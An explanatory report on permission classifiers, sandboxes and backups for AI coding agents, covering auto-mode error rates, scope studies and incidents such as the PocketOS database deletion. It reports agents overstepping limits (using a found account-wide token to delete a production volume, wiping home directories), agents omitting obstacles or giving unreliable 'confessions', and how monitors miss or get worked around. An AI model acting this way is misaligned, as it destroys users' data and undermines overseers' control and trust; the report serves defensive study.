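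When the classifier blocks a command, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised, as the agent at PocketOS did. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

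| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data transfers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it matters most for mistakes because the data transfers were synthetic.

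If an agent takes 10,000 actions and one in 1,000 is harmful, then 10 are harmful and 9,990 are harmless. The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption, not a measurement.

| Check | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| First stage alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| A person who catches 13.6% | 8.6 | Not measured |

With both stages, 1.7 harmful actions are expected to run, or between 0.9 and 3.0 across the interval. The reasoning stage prevents about 800 wrong blocks but lets roughly one more harmful action run. Together, the stages block about 48 actions, of which only eight, or one in six, are harmful. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, one in fifty blocked actions would be harmful. A share that low would be intolerable if every block interrupted a person, but here the agent usually just has to make one more attempt.

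The rate in the last row comes from the tester experiment, so the row compares different kinds of harmful action. Some of the 52 overeager actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so humans caught 100% of those. Anthropic accordingly said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. With ask rules, a user can keep prompts for a few critical commands and leave the rest to the classifier. Fewer prompts should help users pay attention, but the testers caught only 17% even at the start of a session, so users would also need to know what the command affects.

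### Consent that the request doesn't spell out

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The classifier treats the request for a clean-up as permission for the force-push, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic's engineers reworded the classifier's instructions, but every version they tried did more harm than good.

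Earlier approvals are also poor evidence of consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. A classifier trained on them could learn to approve commands as a tired user would.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the exact targets or the acceptable risk were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. The researchers note that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they made every request ambiguous on purpose.

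In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests through Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks to have old experiment files deleted without saying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the checker approved an agent's proposal to delete someone else's.

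Of the 143 actions that broke the answer key's limits, 132 broke rules that the checkers had no way of knowing, because the rules appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and software component the agent could touch, and had each checker judge the same actions again.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
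|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Claude Code's figures are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions. In three rounds with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The improvement is much larger than this variation.

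A stronger model didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents ran all 128 tasks again with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers had taken the sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A real user may forget a limit, and nobody has tested what happens then.

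The same study measured how hiding tool outputs affects a checker's accuracy. Using a checker modelled on Qwen Code's, which also receives no tool outputs, the researchers stated the limits and tested cancellations of computing jobs. The command contains only a job number, and the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. The checker missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without that output and 4% with it. When nobody had stated the limits, adding tool outputs didn't reduce the overall share of misses, since knowing who owns a job doesn't help without a rule about ownership. Anthropic leaves tool outputs out mainly because they could contain planted instructions, which the tests didn't include.

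### Actions the classifier never reviews

Ji and colleagues also found that 36.8% of the 253 actions they examined were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead, with the same result. On tasks that involved deleting old files, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions that went too far. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far.

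Like CARE, the classifier can miss what a program does. Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on the same tasks as Caper, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model. On SABER, auto mode left about as much harm as CARE (14.8% of tasks), and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks safely (44.0%). When the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% of tasks still ended in harm. In one, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, and auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. Because the classifier model was replaced, these results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's current product.

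Auto mode's record against deliberate attacks looks much better, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest models, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the results on attacks. Willison's example is a package with instructions for the agent to download model files using a second package before running the tests. The second package steals data, and nothing in the command shows this.

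### Similar reviewers from other companies

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, and an automatic reviewer handles only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and asked the user three times. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

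OpenAI also gives Codex's reviewer different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and tool output, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that it approved more out-of-scope actions than Claude Code's reviewer. Their records point to one possible reason. After they had stated the limits, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. The two reviewers judged different agents' actions, so this isn't a clean test of the two designs.

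In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that the classifier in the code editor Cursor has access to the project's files, so it can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly and took mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the classifier's instructions were unclear. Cursor warns users in its announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, that the feature is "not a security boundary".

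In VS Code, Copilot still asks the user by default, and a model makes some of the decisions only if the user selects "Assisted permissions". Users can give that model standing instructions, such as to ask before installing packages but not before running tests. They can use these to state the kind of limits that were missing from the requests in Yang and colleagues' tests, although Microsoft describes the instructions as guidance for the model and not as guaranteed checks.

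## Files lost on developers' computers, and the sandboxes meant to prevent it

Auto mode and similar reviewers evaluate a command before it runs, using its text and the surrounding conversation. In 2025 and 2026, users reported three cases in which an agent destroyed their files because of something hard to see in advance: a folder that did not exist, links that led out of a folder, and a safety script that did not work.

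### A folder that was never created

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder first. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder, then moved the files. Afterwards Gupta couldn't find the new folder, and the agent couldn't find the files.

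Gupta's explanation is that the Windows `move` command does two different things. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. If nothing of that name exists, `move` renames the file. Here is the effect on three made-up files:

| Command | If `mkdir new` worked | If `mkdir new` failed |
|---|---|---|
| `move plan.txt new` | The folder `new` contains `plan.txt` | `plan.txt` is now a file called `new` |
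| `move code.py new` | The folder also contains `code.py` | `code.py` is now called `new`, and the plan is gone |
| `move notes.txt new` | The folder contains all three files | `notes.txt` is now called `new`, and the code is gone |

Every `move` in the right-hand column succeeds, so no error message appears, but only the last file remains, under a name nobody would look for.

This explanation is a reconstruction. The agent's message, quoted by Slashdot, that `mkdir` "likely failed silently" was a guess made after the loss. The explanation also requires a version of `move` that overwrites files without confirmation, and the one in PowerShell, a Windows command interpreter, normally won't overwrite them. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* uses similarly cautious wording and links to a "purported record" of the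 session. Still, the explanation accounts for why the old folder was empty and the new one did not exist.

### Checks before and after a step

When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, which is zero for success and something else for failure. A shell can use this code to decide whether to run the next command, as in `mkdir new && move plan.txt new`, where `&&` means that the second command runs only if the first succeeds. The software that runs an agent's commands can also check the exit code and stop a sequence at the first failure, even if the model would have continued.

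Exit codes help only if the failing program reports its failure. Gupta's session lacked a stronger check that WinBuzzer calls "read-after-write", which means looking at the result of a step before relying on it. Listing the new folder before the first `move` would have shown that it didn't exist, even if `mkdir` had reported success. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the agent that built a website in the wrong directory needed the same check after its `cd` command.

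Some commands can be written to enforce the condition themselves. On Linux, `mv plan.txt new/` fails if `new` is not a folder, because of the trailing slash, and `mv -n` does not overwrite existing files. A static check could require these forms without inspecting the disk.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for exit codes and folder listings, which come from the computer and don't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

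### Folders that lead elsewhere

Checking after each step is too late if a single step does all the damage. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the project analysed historical stock-options data and the job was to rebuild a testing environment. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. A program that opens a junction gets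 the contents of the folder it points to.

Suppose `C:\mirror\data` is a junction to `C:\project\data`. A script meant to delete everything under `C:\mirror` enters `data` as if it were a normal folder and finds `C:\mirror\data\prices.csv`. Because the path starts with `C:\mirror`, the script deletes the file, which was actually stored in `C:\project\data`.

The script's log counted 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the other 48,218 to the live project, including files in `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's history. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. The script made several hundred deletions a second, too fast for anyone to step in, and the agent warned the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

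Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relied on a since-deleted Reddit post. The mechanism is plausible whatever the exact numbers, because following links by mistake is a well-known fault in deletion scripts.

A script can guard against it by resolving each path, which means working out the real location after following all links:

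1. Resolve the folder that the script may empty, and stop if it turns out to be a home directory or a whole drive.
2. For each item inside, ask whether it is a link. If so, remove the link itself and don't go in.
3. Resolve the path of everything else, and delete it only if its real location is inside the permitted folder.

Resolving only the starting folder would not have helped, because `C:\mirror` was a real folder and the links were inside it. The comparison in the third step also has to match whole folder names. Otherwise a script with permission to empty `/tmp/agent-1` would also accept `/tmp/agent-10`, because the longer path begins with the same characters.

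CARE follows links in the paths in a command, but a command that runs a clean-up script may include only the script's path. A dry run, which lists the files the script would delete without deleting them, is more informative in that case. It would have listed 55,550 files for a mirror that held 7,332. If the script printed resolved paths, the list would also have shown that thousands of those files were inside the live project.

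Resolving paths also shows when two different paths lead to the same folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a user's report from August 2026. The agent was working in a Unix-style shell on Windows, where a path such as `/c/Users/anna/` means the same folder as `C:\Users\anna\`. It apparently mistook the Unix-style path for a misplaced backup and deleted it with `rm -rf`, which wiped the user's profile folder. A program that resolved the path before deleting anything would have identified it as the profile folder.

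### A deletion test on a real home directory

Later that month an agent wrote a script with a safeguard of this kind and lost the files while testing it. The software developer Sebastien Guillemot describes the incident in the thread *Bad news* (2026). Agents on Guillemot's machine kept filling `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of leftover files. Guillemot asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` that would be cleared automatically.

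The model proposed a script to detect which agents were still running, so that the clean-up wouldn't delete files in use. Guillemot objected that the script was too complicated. The model then started an unrequested critical review of its own design. The review set off Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and each time the service switched to an older model, first Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Opus 4.8.

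Opus 4.8 pointed out that `/tmp` might contain a symbolic link, the Unix counterpart of a junction, and that clearing the folder could then delete data elsewhere. It wrote a delete script that was supposed to reject any path outside `/tmp`. To prove that this worked, Opus 4.8 ran the script on Guillemot's home directory. The script deleted the home directory, while the leftovers in `/tmp` remained.

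Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports the loss of 700 gigabytes and a week's work. The headline gives the cause as a "variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program use the same variable name for different things. The article also suggests that the switch from Fable to an older model may have contributed. One run is no evidence for that, since nobody knows what Fable would have done. Guillemot recovered part of the data. Many files were on GitHub, others existed in several places on the disk, and Codex pieced together fragments with disk-recovery tools.

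The model had correctly identified the danger from links, and testing the script was sensible, but it mistakenly chose a test that would be harmless only if the script worked. It could have checked the script just as well with a throwaway folder outside `/tmp` containing one worthless file.

Setting up a throwaway home directory can go wrong as well. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI for a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex. Most commonly, the model had tried to make the variable `$HOME`, which holds the path of the home directory, point to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real one. Here is one way this could happen:

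`export HOME=/tmp/test`

`rm -rf "$HOME"`

These lines delete only the test folder if they run together in one shell. But many agents start a new shell for each command, which resets `$HOME` to its normal value, so the second line deletes the user's files. Sottiaux added that these deletions mostly happened in full access mode, with both the sandbox and automatic review off.

### How a sandbox confines an agent

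To delete a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which either deletes the file or returns an error. A sandbox adds rules for the kernel to apply to these requests. The kernel follows any links and applies the rules to the real file, whether the request comes from `rm`, a Python script or a Makefile. Every program the agent starts inherits the same limits, as do any programs started by those programs. A sandbox therefore avoids the weakness of CARE and auto mode, which can approve a script without determining what it does.

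Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built such an environment from standard Linux features to find out how well agents work in it. Their strictest version has three kinds of limit:

| Limit | What the agent can do | What it gets if it tries more |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Write to the project folders, `/tmp` and its own settings and caches, and only read everything else | An error that the file system is read-only |
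| Network | Reach 205 domains that developers commonly need, plus the servers of its own provider | A refusal from the proxy, the program that relays its connections |
| Privileges | Act as an ordinary user, with no way to become administrator | An error that the operation is not permitted |

The proxy runs under the administrator's account, so the agent can't reconfigure it or switch it off. The file limits don't restrict reading, so they protect against damage but not leaks. Before each run, probes check that forbidden operations fail, that permitted ones work, and that tricks such as nested shells don't get round the limits. If a required probe fails, the run does not start. These probes serve the same purpose as the test on Guillemot's machine, but they run in a disposable cloud sandbox.

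Commercial coding agents offer similar protection, but it has gaps. Like Codex, Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach. The developer who lost 48,218 files was working on Windows. Antipov points out that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is available there only if the user has installed WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows.

Restricting some of an agent's tools is no substitute for restricting every process. A longer version of the Gemini CLI message, in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage mirrors, gives security constraints as the reason the agent couldn't search outside the project folder, which was by then empty. The `move` commands had apparently taken the files out of that folder. If so, the restriction made the files harder to look for but hadn't prevented the commands from moving them.

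Sandboxes can also obstruct ordinary work, and then people switch them off, as they do with permission prompts. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports that Codex deleted files outside the project, increasing the free space on a drive from about 180 to 420 gigabytes. The user had turned on full access because the agent could create files in the sandbox only by running Python scripts.

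### Which losses each check would have prevented

Judging by the users' accounts, no check that acts before the damage would have covered all three cases:

| | Gemini CLI | Junctions | Guillemot's home directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming each result before the next step | Prevented | Not prevented, because one script did all the deleting | Not prevented, because the test itself did the damage |
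| Resolving every path before deleting | Not prevented, because the files were overwritten by moves | Prevented | Unclear, because the script was meant to check locations and failed |
| Sandbox that allows writing only in the working folder | Prevented if the new folder was to be outside it | Prevented only if the live project was outside it | Prevented for everything outside it |
| Recent snapshot that the agent can't delete | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |

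The sandbox does worst in the junction case. A coding agent normally works in the project folder and has to be able to write there because its job is to change those files. If the agent tries to delete `prices.csv` from that folder, the kernel can check whether the agent is allowed to delete it, but not whether the user wanted it deleted.

Narrower limits would help. If the clean-up script had been allowed to write only to the mirror, the kernel would have blocked all 48,218 deletions in the live project, regardless of any links. But someone has to work out in advance which folders each step needs, and in this case the agent was choosing the steps. Making `.git` read-only would protect the project's history, but the agent could no longer save its own changes to Git. Regularly copying the history to another server would protect it while still letting the agent save changes, provided the agent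 can't erase the copy.

### How agents behave when the system refuses

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models, each in a fixed agent program, on the 89 command-line tasks of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction: with no limits, as an ordinary user instead of an administrator, and with all the limits in the earlier table. The agents learned about the limits only through error messages.

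Seven tasks turned out to be impossible under the strictest rules. On the other 82, the results were as follows:

| Outcome | No limits | Ordinary user | All limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

After a refusal, agents almost always kept trying until time ran out or handed in something that didn't work. About three quarters of the drop in solved tasks came from taking away administrator rights. The file and network limits, together with the tighter privilege rules, lowered the share of solved tasks by only another 1.8 percentage points. Agents on a developer's own computer usually run with an ordinary user's rights anyway, so the drop from adding a sandbox may be closer to the smaller figure.

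The limits affected models in different ways. These are the two extremes in cost, measured on all 89 tasks:

| | Solved, no limits | Solved, all limits | Cost of one round, no limits | Cost of one round, all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least of any model's, and its cost rose by far the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. With three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little, but a difference as large as 16% versus 167% in added cost is unlikely to be due to chance.

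To find out what raised the cost, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per condition on each of two tasks. When compiling a large program, it succeeded in 84% of runs under the limits, about as often as without them, but the typical run cost 2.9 times as much. On a task that uses the machine-learning library Caffe, its success rate fell from 90% to 29% under the limits, and the cost tripled. Nearly all of the added cost came from workarounds. When the agent couldn't install a tool in the usual way, it built the tool from source code or looked for substitute data.

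This persistence is a reason to prefer limits that the operating system enforces over a list of forbidden commands. An agent that tries another route after a refusal will sometimes find a command the list doesn't cover, even if it isn't trying to evade the list. The kernel blocks the forbidden operation whichever command the agent uses. In the study, the routes that worked went through permitted servers and folders, as they should.

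Network refusals were the most common. Of 2,051 runs with complete records under the strictest rules, 500 hit a network refusal, 283 a privilege refusal and 158 a file refusal. Runs that hit the network limit recorded 10.5 refusals on average. Someone who mainly wants to prevent file loss could restrict file writes and leave the network more open. However, the experiment did not test that combination, and an open network allows other kinds of damage.

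Users can also predict which tasks a sandbox will disrupt. Terminal-Bench comes with a reference solution for each task, and Davidovich and colleagues replayed these under the strictest rules. On the 50 tasks where the reference solution still worked, agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 where it broke but another solution existed, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before letting any agent into a planned sandbox, a company could likewise run its usual build and test scripts there and allow whatever access legitimate work requires. That might also keep people from switching the sandbox off.

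The study measured how much the limits hindered agents, not how much damage they prevent. Its tasks come from a benchmark that normally gives agents complete freedom inside a container, so agents that know their limits in advance might waste less effort than those in the study.

### Snapshots

When an agent must be able to change files, the remaining protection is the ability to restore them. A snapshot preserves the state of a disk at one moment. File systems such as ZFS use copy-on-write, which means they write changed data to a new place instead of overwriting the old. They can therefore take a snapshot by keeping the existing data, without copying any files, and the snapshot takes up additional space only as files are changed or deleted.

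In *agent deletes user's .git*, Gemini CLI user kingarrrt reports that the agent deleted their `.git` folder while repairing a Git submodule, a project nested inside another. The user writes that the loss would have been critical without ZFS snapshots. This is one anecdote, but the three larger losses are of the same type, and a snapshot from just before each deletion would have contained all the missing files.

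With hourly snapshots, a user can lose up to an hour's work, so the best time to take a snapshot is just before the agent runs a command. Caper works similarly, undoing a trial run if its judge rejects the result. Version control can also recover some lost work. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion had told Claude to commit its work after every command, and when the agent deleted a main source file by mistake, it restored the file with an undo command. This only works for files under version control, and only while the history survives.

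Snapshots have to be protected from the agent as well, since an agent with administrator rights could delete them. They also keep deleted data on the disk, so clearing `/tmp` frees no space until the snapshots that include the old files expire. This is a problem for someone like Guillemot, whose disk was filling up, but excluding `/tmp` from the snapshots would solve it.

If an agent deletes data held by an online service, recovery depends on that service's backups, or on soft delete if the service offers it.

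## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, which hosts other companies' software and data. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database with a single request to Railway.

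Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave the founder's account the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. Nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that proves to a service that a program may use it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send this instruction:

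`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The volume held the production database, which customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the snapshots that Railway stored with the volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but the rental businesses were operating again by the time Crane posted, with large gaps in their data. On Monday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's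 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane published this as a confession, and many headlines repeated it.

A model generates such a reply from the text in its context. Here, that text included the agent's earlier commands, its rules and a question from someone whose data had just been deleted, but no record of the computation that produced the deletion. Logs can confirm which file the agent read and which request it sent, but the reply can't establish that the agent "guessed". The reply is also the only evidence that the agent mistook the volume for a staging volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* likewise cautions that the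 apology doesn't show understanding, and notes that agents can be sycophantic.

Agents also admit to mistakes they haven't made. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which someone falsely accuses an agent of an error. In one task, a compliance officer claims that a scan has found a leak in a published incident summary, although the records show that the security team approved the summary and that it contains no secrets. GPT-5.6 Sol partly accepted the accusation and removed the summary. In 35% of all its runs, it both damaged correct work and took the blame for an error. The PocketOS agent did make a mistake, but its admission is no better than these as evidence of the cause.

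### A valid and authorised request

Railway's API accepts requests written in GraphQL, a language in which a published schema lists every operation and the values it takes. Railway's *Public API* documentation distinguishes errors of syntax, errors against the schema and refusals of permission:

| Check | A request that would fail | The PocketOS request |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | One with a missing bracket | Passed |
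| Schema | One that names an operation that doesn't exist | Passed |
| Authorisation | One whose token has no access to the volume | Passed |

A request to delete an abandoned test volume would have differed only in its ID, so no syntax check could have told the two apart. Constrained decoding with Railway's schema would have let the model write either request. CARE might also have missed the deletion, since it allows plain `curl` transfers and the word `volumeDelete` appears only in the data that `curl` sends. A classifier such as auto mode could have compared the deletion with the user's request, which didn't mention deleting anything.

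Authorisation was the only one of Railway's three checks that could have stopped the request, and its result depended on what the token allowed.

### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a more limited token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab answers for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could choose tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, down to a single environment, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

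The older documentation supports Railway on this point, since its *Public API Reference* already listed three types of token in August 2025. But Crane was right that tokens could not be limited to particular operations. In *API token read only access*, a thread on Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token and was told that tokens inherit the user's own access. Railway's current list still has no read-only token, although apps that connect through its login system can request narrower permissions.

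This matters because a token for one environment might not have saved the database:

| Token in the file | Result of the same deletion request |
|---|---|
| Whole account (the actual one) | Railway deletes the volume |
| Staging environment only | Railway refuses, because the volume is in production |
| Production environment only | Railway presumably deletes the volume |
| Domain changes only (not on offer) | Railway refuses |

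If Crane used the token to manage domains for the live service, the token needed access to production. In that case, only a limit on the token's operations would have allowed it to change a domain but not delete a disk.

Excess permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Excess permissions persist because the people who hold them seldom use them, but agents are more likely to. In 544 test scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have worked.

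Another approach is to keep tokens where the agent can't read them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a design in which the agent only names the service to use, and a separate program adds the token to the request. With this design, an agent at PocketOS would have found no token in a file. The separate program must still use a token with narrow permissions, or it will attach full account access to a deletion request.

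Restricting one credential also achieves little if the agent can get round it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested which safeguards limit the damage. The agent in that experiment had no shell, because a shell would have offered ways round one of the safeguards. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, could search files and run `curl`.

### Backups and responsibility

Crane criticizes Railway most harshly for storing a volume's snapshots with the volume, so that one deletion removed both, and argues that such copies shouldn't be called backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any. The old API route had deleted the backup entries along with the volume, which made the backups look unavailable.

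The recovery shows that a usable copy existed, but PocketOS couldn't see or restore it, and for more than a day Railway couldn't promise to restore it either. Other customers can't count on the same rescue. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported accidentally replacing a production volume and asked whether Railway had its own copies. The user was told that customers have to turn on backups themselves, and that there was "no path forward" if the volume had been wiped instead of deleted.

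By February 2026, Railway had listed this caveat in its backup documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS could have learned this and kept a recent copy elsewhere. In his post, Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says little about PocketOS's own part. Abdelwahab stresses that the request was authenticated, that the API treated it like any other, and that the agent had chosen to make a deletion nobody had asked for. Tom's Hardware found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

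*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines how such losses might be insured, attributes the failure to two missing technical limits: the agent could access a broad token, and one call could delete both the data and the backups. PocketOS could have fixed the backup problem without Railway's help, but only part of the token problem, because Railway offered no token limited to domains. Both companies therefore share responsibility, and Railway effectively admitted through its own changes that its API was too easy to misuse.

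The current guide, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, recommends three kinds of backup for a production database:

| Backup | What it can restore | Survives deletion of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Volume snapshot | The state at scheduled times | No |
| Point-in-time recovery | Any moment in roughly the last four weeks | No, according to the guide |
| Exported copy stored elsewhere | The state when someone made the copy | Yes |

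The guide's sample script can send the exported copy to another storage area on Railway or to a different provider. An account-wide token like the one at PocketOS gives access to all of a customer's resources on Railway, so the copy would be out of an agent's reach only if it were stored with another provider, under credentials the agent couldn't find.

The guide also tells customers to practise restoring the copy into a spare database and to record how long this takes and how old the copy is. The age of the copy determines how much work a company would lose, and at PocketOS the copy was three months old.

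### A 48-hour delay

Railway already waited 48 hours before destroying the data in a volume deleted through its website, but it had no such delay for deletions through the API. A Railway employee confirmed this difference when replying to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions now have the same delay. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays deleting the backups.

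Soft delete works whatever the reason for the deletion, so nobody has to identify mistaken requests in advance. It also gives an agent no refusal to work around, because the deletion appears to succeed. The customer's service still loses its database until someone restores it, so soft delete shortens an outage but doesn't prevent it.

The delay also helps only if someone notices the loss within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company that closed for the weekend would have discovered the loss on Monday, and the 48 hours would have run out on Sunday afternoon. The delay doesn't cover every way of losing data either. The reply to muckenhammer-create shows that it didn't protect a volume that someone had wiped. If an agent deletes a table inside the database, the volume remains and the delay never starts. Point-in-time recovery is meant for that case.

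### Would the agent have confirmed a second prompt?

Crane complained that the API didn't ask for confirmation before deleting a production volume. One objection is that programs, not people, use an API. If Railway had replied "Are you sure?", the agent would have answered yes, and if deletion had required two requests, it would have sent both.

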